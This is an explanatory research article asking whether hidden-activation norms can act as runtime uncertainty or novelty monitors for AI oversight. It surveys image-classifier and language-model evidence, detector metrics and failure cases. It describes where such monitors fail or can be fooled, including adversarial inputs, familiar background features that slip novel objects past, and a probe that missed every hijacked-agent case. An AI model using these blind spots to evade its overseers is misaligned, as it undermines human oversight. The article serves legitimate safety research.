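# Can hidden activation norms serve as runtime uncertainty signals for AI oversight?

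## What a norm measures and what an overseer needs to know

Activation monitoring is the practice of reading the numbers inside a neural network while it runs, so that an overseer (a person, or a program acting for one) can catch a bad output before anyone relies on it. Most activation monitors must first learn from labelled examples, but the norm requires no such training. It is the length of the vector of numbers that the network holds at some point between input and output, and it takes almost no time to compute. Researchers have proposed it as a sign that an image classifier faces an unfamiliar picture and, more recently, that a language model is in the middle of a hard step of reasoning. Whether an overseer can use it depends on what the norm measures and which of several problems the overseer is looking for.

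### Hidden states and their length

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer the model holds one vector per token, the hidden state. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, every layer adds its output to the vectors it received, so the hidden state is a running sum. The usual name for this sum is the residual stream. After the last layer a matrix converts the hidden state into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

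$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An image classifier also ends with logits, one per class. Output entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how spread out the probabilities are. Two options at 50% each give an entropy of one bit, while a split of 99% to 1% gives about 0.08 bits.

The L2 norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a toy hidden state $h = (3, -4, 12)$,

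$$\|h\| = \sqrt{9 + 16 + 144} = 13.$$

Real hidden states have many more entries. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 entries in each hidden state, so every token yields 32 norms, each summarizing 4,096 numbers. A norm does not record direction. The vectors $(13, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, -13)$ also have length 13, although the final matrix would in general turn the three into quite different predictions. This loss matters if models represent concepts as directions, a hypothesis that underlies much interpretability research, including *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026).

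Unlike the norm, probes and sparse autoencoders use the direction of a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled hidden states to predict a property, such as whether an answer is wrong. Someone has to collect those labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) object that every new model needs its own sparse autoencoder, which takes considerable resources, and they propose the norm as a signal that the model already provides.

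The norm is attractive because it gives one number per token and layer without labels, training or an extra run of the model. It saves the most compared with monitors that work on text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that having a comparably capable language model check every exchange can double the cost. Some uncertainty measures also need repeated runs. The one in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is computed from hidden states, but it takes ten sampled answers to each question. Copying out activations that already exist takes almost no time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that capturing one layer in a 7-billion-parameter model caused no measurable delay with one request at a time, and a delay of 0.067% with eight. A probe reuses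 the same activations, so the norm saves only a trivial amount of computing time over a probe, but it avoids the labelling and training.

Computing a norm requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who uses the model only through its developer's interface does not have. The customer could run the transcript through a second, open model and read that model's activations instead, but *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) notes that this brings back the extra pass. The same norm also may not mean the same thing in every model. In an image classifier, the length of the last hidden vector directly affects the logits, whereas most language models rescale that vector first.

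### Five things that go by the name of uncertainty

People who want a model to signal its uncertainty may mean a spread-out prediction, ignorance that more data would remove, an unfamiliar input, an error in the output, or harm from the output. These often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but in any pair, one can occur without the other.

A spread-out prediction is the easiest to pin down, because output entropy measures it. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the general form. Uncertainty is the loss that a predictor expects from its own best action:

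$$h[p] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\,[\ell(a^*, z)]$$

Here $p$ is the predicted distribution over outcomes $z$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $a^*$ is the action with the smallest expected loss under $p$. If the action is to state a probability for every outcome, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, then $h$ is the entropy. If the action is a single guess and the loss is squared error, $h$ is the variance. In both cases, $h$ is computed from the predictor's own distribution, not from the truth.

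Output probabilities alone do not show an overseer whether more data would reduce a predictor's uncertainty. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, while another has either two heads or two tails and nobody has seen it land. A sensible predictor gives heads a 50% probability for both coins, so the entropy is one bit in each case. A single toss would reveal how the second coin always lands, but no number of past tosses helps predict the first. Uncertainty that more data would remove is called epistemic, and the rest is called aleatoric.

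Researchers disagree about what these terms mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a case much like the second coin, in which a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models that predict opposite outcomes. Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal under one published definition, because the two models contradict each other, but close to zero under another, because only two models are left. A third family of definitions treats epistemic uncertainty as a kind of novelty, measured by distance from the training examples. Even the claim that the fair coin's uncertainty is irreducible is arguable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so uncertainty is irreducible only given a certain way of modelling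 the problem.

An input is novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD), when it comes from a different source than the training or reference data; inputs from the same source are in-distribution (ID). A familiar input can still have an uncertain answer, as with a question about how a fair coin will land. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse case, in which a classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separate the two animals. The paper also points out that with unlimited training data on cats and dogs, nothing would remain to learn about the classifier's parameters and its epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero, but an airplane would still be OOD.

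An error is a mismatch between a model's output and the truth, and it can occur even when the model's prediction is not spread out and the model knows the answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) gave trivia questions to three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. They selected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then changed the surrounding prompt until it answered incorrectly. The models gave some of these wrong answers with high certainty, at rates from 9% to 43%. A model can also be ignorant without making an error, as when it correctly guesses a birthday it has no record of.

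Novelty is also an imperfect guide to error. It is hard to say what counts as novel for a language model that has read much of the internet, so Suresh and colleagues used misspellings as a stand-in. They put typos into 5% of the words in the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%. The model still answered most of the misspelled questions correctly, and it got almost one in eleven of the clean ones wrong.

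Harm can occur when none of the other four is present. Suppose a capable model writes working attack code for a criminal. The request looks ordinary, the prediction is sharp, no relevant knowledge is missing and the code is correct. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes are meant to detect requests of this kind, chose cyberattacks partly because harmful prompts there closely resemble those of people defending their own systems. Conversely, a wrong answer in a pub quiz hurts nobody, and neither does a wide spread of probabilities over the first word of a poem.

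These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If a question is ambiguous, the model can ask the user to clarify, as Kirchhof and colleagues recommend. If the model lacks knowledge, it can look up the answer. A strange input may deserve human review, an error needs checking against a source, and a harmful output needs blocking even when the prediction behind it is sharp. If the norm rose in all five cases, an overseer would know that something was wrong but not what to do about it.

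### How to score a detector

Two measures recur in the evidence. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case (say, a wrong answer) above a random negative one (a right answer), with half credit for ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

If two wrong answers have norms of 15 and 11, and two right answers have norms of 12 and 9, there are four ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the larger norm in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing the sign turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, but the user has to know beforehand whether wrong answers tend to have larger or smaller norms.

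The false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, measures how well a detector identifies novel inputs. The experimenter sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs as normal, then measures the share of OOD inputs it also accepts, so lower is better. The name is confusing because a "false positive" here is an OOD input accepted as normal, while the rate of false alarms on ID inputs is fixed at 5%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) notes that some studies do the opposite, setting the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and reporting the share of ID inputs the detector rejects.

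Both numbers describe a detector on a particular pair of datasets. In 2017, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reported that a new method had cut the false-positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. When Li and colleagues tested 14 later image models, detectors using scores computed from the logits missed more than 60% of OOD images on average. They also compared OOD images with in-distribution images that show several objects, for which a classifier has good reason to divide its probability among several classes. The AUROC on this harder comparison was only about 0.6.

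Another weakness of AUROC is that it averages over every possible threshold, while an overseer has to use a single one. Gao tested a monitor designed to catch AI agents hijacked by malicious instructions. It reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the attacker's goal.

### Five conditions for a useful norm

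The argument for norm monitoring is that the norm shifts when a model is having difficulty, so an overseer should watch the norm and intervene when it crosses a threshold. This works only if five things are true.

1. Variation. The norm changes systematically with the input. If it is much the same for every input, or wanders at random, there is nothing to read.

2. Specificity. The change reflects uncertainty or novelty and not something else, such as how far into the text a token stands. The norm need not play any part in how the model reaches its answer. In a survey of 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, stress that a useful predictor may be no part of the model's own computation. An alarm can run on a mere correlate, but only for as long as the correlation lasts.

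3. Stable direction. The sign of the relation and a workable threshold hold across models, tasks and layers. If a large norm goes with confidence in one network and with doubt in another, somebody has to establish the sign afresh each time, which takes labelled examples. The claim that norms need no labels would then be false in practice.

4. Added value. The norm tells the overseer more than the output probabilities already do. The model computes those anyway, so they are the fair comparison. Gao adds a limit from information theory: activations are a fixed function of everything the model has read, so they cannot contain anything about the outcome that is absent from that material. At best they make it cheaper or easier to extract.

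5. Relevance to risk. What the norm tracks is what the overseer worries about. A flawless detector of novelty would be valuable to someone who fears strange inputs, and it would wave through the attack code.

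## Why image classifiers give familiar inputs larger norms

The idea of using a norm as a warning comes from image classifiers. Between 2018 and 2024, several groups measured the feature norm, the length of the last hidden vector before the class scores. In most of the networks they tried, images from the training classes produced longer vectors than other images did. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) reported this for a small network that classified handwritten digits. Characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi, often produced shorter vectors than digits did, though the two groups overlapped. Such networks are tiny by 2026 standards, and some larger modern ones break the pattern. But the arithmetic of the small ones is simple enough to show where the pattern comes from.

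### Length and confidence

Let $f$ be the feature vector of an image and $W_i$ the vector of weights for class $i$. Leaving aside a constant bias term, the logit of class $i$ is

$$v_i = W_i \cdot f = \|W_i\|\,\|f\|\cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, start from this identity. Once training ends, the class weights are the same for every image. If two images have feature vectors that point in the same direction, only $\|f\|$ can differ between them, and it multiplies all the logits at once. Suppose an image has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes:

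| Feature norm | Logits | Probability of top class | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506 | 1.47 bits |
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 1.20 bits |
| Double | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.64 bits |

Changing the length of the activation vector changes how confident the classifier is in its top class, but never changes the ranking of the classes, which depends only on the vector's direction. At zero length, all three classes would get a probability of one third.

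Training rewards this confidence. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class. If the first class is right, doubling the norm cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. If the second class is right, doubling raises it from 1.41 to 2.14. More generally, if a factor $s$ multiplies all the logits, then at $s = 1$ the loss changes at the rate

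$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \sum_i p_i v_i - v_y,$$

where $y$ is the right class. The rate is negative whenever the right class has a higher logit than the probability-weighted average, as it does for any image that the network classifies correctly. The probability never quite reaches 1, so extra length always brings some further reduction. Yu and colleagues draw the same conclusion: cross-entropy forces up the norms of both the features and the class weights.

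This explains why training images get long vectors, but not why unfamiliar images, which pass through the same weights, get shorter ones. Evidence also suggests that the reward for length is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues trained a network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Feature norms fell during training, yet they still differed between familiar and unfamiliar images. In *MagFace*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that, in a face-recognition network trained with the ordinary softmax loss, the loss on an image was almost independent of the length of its vector.

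A feature vector can have a large norm and still produce an uncertain prediction. For example, if two classes have weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the feature vector $(10, 10)$ gives each class a probability of 50%, even though its norm is about 14. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) distinguishes a feature vector's distance from the origin, which is its norm, from its distance to the boundary between classes.

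### A classifier hidden in the layer

Park and colleagues gave the fullest theoretical account in 2023. They proved that, under certain conditions, a vector's L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) equals the confidence of a second, unintentionally trained classifier.

The proof concerns a plain stack of layers. In the common case, each layer ends in a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For any given input, each ReLU either keeps its number or turns it into zero, so all the layers after a hidden vector $a$ act together as one matrix $C$, which depends on the input, and the final logits are $Ca$. Park and colleagues then replace each positive entry in $C$ with $+1$ and every other entry with $-1$. The resulting matrix, applied to $a$, is the hidden classifier. Its row for a class lists which neurons should be on for that class and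 which should be off. If training has aligned $a$ closely enough with the right class's row of $C$, and turned it far enough away from the other rows, the hidden classifier still picks the right class.

For example, take $a = (3, 0, 2)$, which has an L1 norm of 5. A class with the row $(1, -1, 1)$ gets a hidden logit of $3 - 0 + 2 = 5$, and a class with the row $(1, 1, -1)$ gets $3 + 0 - 2 = 1$. No row of plus and minus ones can give more than 5, and a row reaches 5 only if it has $+1$ at every active neuron. So as training brings the on-off pattern of $a$ into line with the row for the right class, the L1 norm converges to the hidden classifier's largest logit. For any class $k$ with row $b_k$ and hidden logit $\psi_k$, the gap obeys

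$$0 \le \|a\|_1 - \psi_k \le \|a\|_\infty \,\|\mathrm{sign}(a) - b_k\|_1.$$

Here $\|a\|_\infty$ is the largest entry of $a$ in absolute value, and the last factor grows by 2 for every neuron where the signs disagree. For the class with the row $(1, 1, -1)$, the signs disagree at two neurons, so the bound is $3 \times 4 = 12$, while the actual gap is 4. The bound is loose, but it falls to zero as the number of disagreements does.

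Park and colleagues extend the argument to unfamiliar images using earlier theoretical results that a classifier is less confident on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs under certain regularity conditions. If the hidden classifier's largest logit is small enough on OOD inputs, their norms must be smaller too. This step assumes much of what an overseer would need proved, that the classifier is less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Because the theorem ties the norm to confidence, the norm should fail as an uncertainty signal wherever the hidden classifier is confident without basis.

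The connection between norm and confidence also appears in practice. Park and colleagues trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and tracked the hidden classifier in each layer over 200 passes through the data. As training progressed, the hidden classifiers became more accurate and their predictions less spread out. Sign disagreements became rarer, and the gap between the L1 norm and the largest hidden logit shrank with them.

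Park and colleagues also varied what the network had to learn. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 images under five labelling schemes, then checked whether the feature norm separated CIFAR-10 images from six other image collections.

| Labels used in training | Norm separates training images from OOD images | Separation carries over to new CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
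| True classes | Yes | Yes |
| One label per image, shared with altered copies of it | Yes | Yes |
| One label per image, no copies | Yes | No |
| Two labels assigned at random | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | Nothing to carry over |

Familiar images get larger norms only if training makes the network tell images apart, but the classes can be arbitrary. With random labels, the network can only memorize, so a large norm indicates a memorized image rather than a familiar kind of image. That would be useless to an overseer, because most inputs after deployment are new. The difference in norms between familiar and unfamiliar images carried over to new images only when images with the same label were related.

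### What the plain norm leaves out

The same analysis exposed a weakness in the norm. The hidden logit for the right class adds up the neurons that should be on and subtracts those that should be off. A ReLU never outputs less than zero, so a neuron that is correctly silent contributes nothing, and the norm cannot register its silence. Suppose a familiar image gives $(3, 0, 2, 0, 0)$ and an unfamiliar one gives $(1, 1, 1, 1, 1)$. Both have an L1 norm of 5. Park and colleagues therefore divide by the number of active neurons, written $\|a\|_0$, and call the result the negative-aware norm:

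$$\|a\|_{\text{NAN}} = \frac{\|a\|_1}{\|a\|_0}$$

This gives 2.5 for the familiar image and 1 for the unfamiliar one.

Park and colleagues tested the negative-aware norm on a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Averaged over four OOD datasets, the norm had an AUROC of 0.923 and let through 31.6% of OOD images at the 95% threshold. The top softmax probability had 0.869 and 50.1%. The best competitor on average was ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of distance from the training data, with 0.919 and 37.0%. The negative-aware norm did worse on close-up photographs of textures, where its AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.970 for a purely distance-based method. Park and colleagues attribute this to the score being a classifier's confidence, as their theorem implies, because classifiers can be overconfident about images very unlike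 anything in training.

More troubling, the plain L1 norm, without the division, had an AUROC of 0.580 on ImageNet-1k, not much better than guessing, and misclassified 95.2% of OOD images as familiar. On CIFAR-10 the plain norm had done well, at 0.924, and the division only raised it to 0.949. So on the larger task, nearly all of the signal came from the number of silent neurons rather than from length alone.

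The L2 norm gives more weight to large entries and would separate the two toy vectors above (3.6 against 2.2), so it might have been less affected. But it also does worse on larger tasks. Zhu and He (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Subspace Projection of High-Dimensional Features*, used it on networks trained with a loss that fixes the class centres in advance. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the norm alone gave AUROCs from 0.949 to 0.967 on three OOD datasets. With the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, the AUROCs fell to between 0.769 and 0.789, and at the 95% threshold the norm missed almost nine in ten OOD images. Zhu and He suspect that the network extracts features less well when it has more classes to learn.

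### Why unfamiliar vectors shrink on the way through

Park and colleagues assumed that unfamiliar inputs produce low confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose a reason in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix that responds only to certain directions. Training tends to concentrate the matrix on the few directions that the training data occupy. For example, a layer might copy the first two coordinates of a vector and ignore the third. It would leave $(3, 4, 0)$ at length 5 but shorten $(3, 0, 4)$ from length 5 to length 3. Many such layers may remove most of an unfamiliar input.

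This leaves the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues found that these constants add up to roughly the prediction that would minimize the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, which usually spreads the probability widely across classes.

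Kang and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They rotated handwritten digits by increasing angles and added increasing noise to CIFAR-10 images. As the distortion grew, the product of weights and features in the later layers shrank, and a smaller share of each hidden vector lay along the directions that the weights respond to. Across eight datasets, including one of Amazon product reviews, predictions drifted towards the constant as the inputs became easier to tell from the training data. Kang and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for an idealized two-class network. If the network is deep and wide enough, each layer responds to almost a single direction, so an unfamiliar input produces a large output only if its hidden vectors lie along the right direction in every layer. Because the proof relies on a strong idealization, the measurements are better evidence that the mechanism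 operates in real networks.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the network. They do not yet know which kinds of unfamiliarity produce the shrinkage. This limits how far an overseer can rely on the mechanism, because people may try to get past the monitor.

### Detectors built on the norm

Researchers were using the norm well before anyone had explained it. Dhamija and colleagues turned their observation about Devanagari characters into a training objective, the Objectosphere loss. It trains the network to give images of known classes feature vectors above a minimum length, and to shrink the vectors of sample unknown images (handwritten letters, for the digit classifier) towards zero. Their reasoning is that in a network without bias terms in its last layer, a zero vector makes every logit zero and so every class equally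 likely. They note that zero logits do not imply a zero vector, because a long vector at right angles to all the class weights would also produce them. A drawback of the method is that it needs examples of unknown inputs during training.

In face recognition, the norm is a dependable measure of image quality when the training loss is designed to make it one. Meng and colleagues designed their MagFace loss to produce longer vectors for faces that are easier to match to the right person, so blurred or turned-away faces get short vectors. Their comparison network, trained with the ordinary loss, showed almost no relation between norm and image quality.

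Yu and colleagues wanted a score for existing networks, and found that how well the norm separates familiar from unfamiliar images depends a good deal on which block of layers they measure. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images often activated the last block strongly, so their norms were hard to tell from those of familiar images. The two groups were much easier to separate one block earlier. To choose a block without any OOD data, they cut each training image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the object but keeps the local detail. For each block, they divided the intact image's norm by the shuffled image's norm, and they picked the block with the highest average ratio.

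This worked very well for some networks. On a 28-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it accepted 13.5% of OOD images at the 95% threshold, against 28.7% for the best competing method. On VGG16, an older ImageNet network, it accepted 27.6% against 53.5%. On a 50-layer ResNet, however, it came third, accepting 35.5% against 31.4% for the best method, which clips extreme activations. The chosen block also varied, from the last one in VGG16 to the third from last in VGG11, a smaller version of the same design.

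The relation between norm and familiarity could reverse even within one network. Visually busy OOD images had larger norms than familiar images in the early blocks, which respond to edges, and smaller norms only in deeper blocks, which respond to whole objects. Anyone using norms from an early layer would have had to reverse the rule. This suggests that the condition of stable direction may not hold, even in experiments where the norm did well.

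Two papers from 2024 treat the norm differently. *T2FNorm* rescales features during training but computes the OOD score from the features before rescaling. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* discards the norm, on the grounds that it reflects the classifier's confidence and not the content of the image. Its method estimates how common a feature vector is among the training data, so if the norm were kept, a perfect picture of a cat could count as an outlier merely because its norm is unusually high.

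### Missing familiar features

In 2022 Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis. They argued that novelty detectors based on a classifier's scores work mainly by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A classifier learns features that help separate its training classes. If the training set contains no pangolins, training doesn't push it to learn a feature for their scales. A pangolin therefore activates fewer of the features that count towards known classes, so its feature norm and largest logit are both lower than those of a familiar image.

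In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and images of the other four classes about six. Park and colleagues found that familiar images also leave more neurons inactive. These results can both hold if familiar images produce a few strong activations and unfamiliar ones produce many weak ones, as in the toy vectors for the negative-aware norm.

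Dietterich and Guyer also trained a network on eight kinds of object and blurred the object in each photograph to find out which features depended on it. Across 857 photographs of seven other kinds of object, the loss of features that normally count in favour of a known class explained virtually all of the variation in how novel an image appeared. They measured novelty using the largest logit rather than the norm, but by the decomposition above, the norm is a factor in every logit. They also predicted that hiding a familiar object would make it look novel, and it did. The AUROC for telling known objects from novel ones fell from 0.671 to 0.540 when the known objects were blurred. A monitor of this sort would therefore respond to a dog behind a fence much as it would to an animal it had no class for.

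An image with two objects can produce the opposite error. Suppose a dog on its own activates five features as $(3, 2, 2, 0, 0)$, with an L2 norm of 4.1, and a pangolin gives $(1, 0, 1, 0, 0)$, with a norm of 1.4. With a threshold of 3, the monitor passes the dog and flags the pangolin. If both animals are in one photograph, the pangolin doesn't reduce the features the dog activates, so the norm stays at 4.1 or above. The monitor passes the image, although half of it shows an unfamiliar animal. Many networks average each feature over the whole picture, so the norm would be lower if the dog filled less of the frame, but the same would happen if the rest of the frame were grass. Dietterich and Guyer derived this failure from the hypothesis and did not measure it, because they had removed photographs with several objects from their data. It is hard to see how a norm could avoid this failure,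 since the network has no feature that the pangolin would add.

Such images are not rare. Yu and colleagues noticed that some of the supposedly OOD photographs in their ImageNet tests contained objects from the training classes, such as king penguins and honeycombs. A large norm is a correct response to these objects, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake.

A single new object can cause the same trouble if it resembles something known. A classifier tends to confidently mistake such an object for a familiar one, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the familiarity trap. Someone could also get a novel object past the monitor by adding familiar features to the background. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects in an image and then scoring each one separately. That would deal with the dog and the pangolin, provided the program locating the objects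 can also find kinds it was never trained on.

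## When unfamiliar images have equal or larger norms

In many large image models, photographs of unfamiliar things have longer feature vectors than photographs of familiar ones. Müller and Hein (2025) reported this in *Mahalanobis++*, where they studied why a popular detector of unfamiliar images works well on some models and badly on others that classify at least as accurately. They traced the difference to feature norms, which unintentionally influenced the detector's score. A monitor that flags short vectors would miss unfamiliar images with long ones, which casts doubt on the condition of stable direction.

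### Distance from the training classes

The detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the average vector of the nearest training class, relative to how widely the training images scatter. Let $\mu_c$ be the average feature vector of class $c$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which records how much training images scatter around their class averages in each direction. All classes share one $\Sigma$. The distance from a feature vector $f$ to class $c$ is

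$$d_c(f) = (f - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu_c).$$

Strictly, $d_c$ is a squared distance. The detector takes the smallest $d_c$ over all classes and flags the image if that value exceeds a threshold. Because of the inverse, a deviation counts for more in directions where training images vary little. If the variance is 4 along one axis and 1 along another, a vector 4 units from the class average along the first axis has a distance of $16/4 = 4$, while one 4 units away along the second has a distance of $16/1 = 16$.

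The method treats each class as a Gaussian cloud and assumes that all the clouds have the same shape. In high dimensions, this implies that norms should hardly vary within a class. Take the simplest case, a vector of $d$ independent entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared norm is a sum of $d$ terms that average 1 each. Large and small terms mostly cancel out, so the sum has mean $d$ and a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2d}$. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer (an image model that processes a picture as a series of patches), has feature vectors with 1,024 entries. For a standard Gaussian of that size, the squared norm would be about 1,024, give or take 45, and the norm about 32, give or take 0.7. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, rely on the same fact, that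 typical samples lie near $\sqrt{d}$. Müller and Hein prove a general version in which the norm concentrates around

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu\|^2},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all directions.

Features like these would suit a norm monitor well, because familiar images of one class would all have feature vectors of nearly the same length, and an unusually short or long vector would stand out.

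### Norms in 44 ImageNet models

Müller and Hein found that the average norms of real features in SwinV2-B varied considerably between classes. Norms within a class had heavy tails, with extreme values far more common than in a Gaussian distribution. The norm also correlated with the Mahalanobis distance, so images with short feature vectors got small distances and looked familiar, whether or not they were.

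To test this dependence, Müller and Hein rescaled the feature vectors of unfamiliar images and changed nothing else. When they doubled the vectors' length, the detector flagged every image as unfamiliar. At about half the original length, it accepted every image as familiar, and it did the same at zero length. The formula suggests why. A zero vector's distance to class $c$ is $\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$, which is small if some class has a short average vector and the shared $\Sigma$ is large. Suppose, in one dimension, that class A has mean 2 and variance 1, while class B has mean 10 and variance 25. With equally many images in each, the shared variance is 13. Zero is then at a distance of $4/13 \approx 0.3$ from class A, whereas using A's own variance, the distance would be 4. The long, widely scattered vectors of class B raise the shared variance, which makes vectors near zero look normal.

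Müller and Hein tested mainly on NINCO, a photograph collection whose makers removed any image belonging to an ImageNet class. This avoids the contamination that Yu and colleagues noticed in their own tests. The table gives the share of NINCO images that the detector wrongly accepted at the 95% threshold, with ordinary features and then with each feature vector divided by its norm.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Ordinary features | Norm divided out |
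|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | 84.5% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg2" fine-tuning | 85.1% | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| Average of 44 models | 84.4% | 53.8% | 42.9% |

The 18.4% for ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network, was the best result of any model and method tested on NINCO. Dividing out the norm helped 41 of the 44 models on average across five OOD datasets. Two of the three exceptions were trained with augreg, a tuned mixture of image alterations and other measures against overfitting. In the augreg models, norms varied little and did not correlate with the distance, so there was no norm effect to remove.

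These gains show that length distorted one detector, but length could still carry information about familiarity that another score might use better. The norms themselves are more direct evidence against a norm monitor. Müller and Hein plotted them for a range of models, some pretrained on a larger dataset, and found that natural OOD photographs such as those in NINCO tended to have larger norms than ImageNet images. The two groups overlapped, however. In SwinV2-B, many NINCO images had fairly short vectors, and those were the ones the Mahalanobis detector missed.

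Artificial images behaved in the opposite way. A plain black or single-colour picture activates little in the network and often gets a short vector. The Mahalanobis detector often accepted such pictures as familiar, though they should be the easiest to recognize as foreign. An earlier benchmark had 17 simple tests of this kind, including various kinds of noise. With ordinary features, SwinV2-B failed 10 of them and a vision transformer based on CLIP (a model trained on images with captions) failed 14. With the norm divided out, both passed all 17. A monitor that flags short vectors would do better than the Mahalanobis detector on plain black images and worse on unfamiliar photographs. Flagging both unusually short and unusually long vectors would catch some of each, but miss the many unfamiliar photographs with norms in the ordinary range.

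### Does the earlier pattern depend on how the network was trained?

Müller and Hein say that Park and colleagues' finding that familiar images get larger norms does not hold in general and is based mostly on simple networks trained for a very long time. *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023) makes a similar criticism, noting that Park and colleagues trained their 18-layer network for 800 passes through the data and added extra layers on top.

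This reply fits the CIFAR-10 results better than the ImageNet result, where Park and colleagues' negative-aware norm did well on a 50-layer ResNet. Müller and Hein did not include that score in their benchmark. Still, the results conflict less than they seem to, because the plain norm performed close to chance in that ImageNet test and nearly all of the signal came from counting inactive neurons. Most vision transformers do not end in a ReLU, so almost every neuron would count as active and counting the inactive ones would add nothing.

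Long training can't be the whole explanation either, since Haas and colleagues argue that it should make norms more alike. They start from neural collapse, a pattern seen late in training. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far from the origin and as far apart in angle as possible. This arrangement minimizes cross-entropy loss when feature length is limited. Haas and colleagues suspect that a network reaches it by learning to produce vectors of similar length for almost any input. After 350 passes through CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 gave nearly the same average norm to CIFAR-10 images, photographs of house numbers, scrambled images and pure noise. The norm still detected unfamiliar images slightly better than chance, but not well enough to be competitive.

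Two groups trained the same kind of network at length on the same small images, but one found a useful difference in norms and the other found hardly any. The discrepancy probably comes from details of the training recipe, though nobody has identified which ones.

### Training a network so that its norm is informative

Haas and colleagues restored the signal by adding two lines of code. During training, the network divides each feature vector $z$ by its norm before computing the class scores, so the loss depends only on the direction of $z$. After training, the length of $z$ before the division serves as the familiarity score, and images with short vectors count as unfamiliar.

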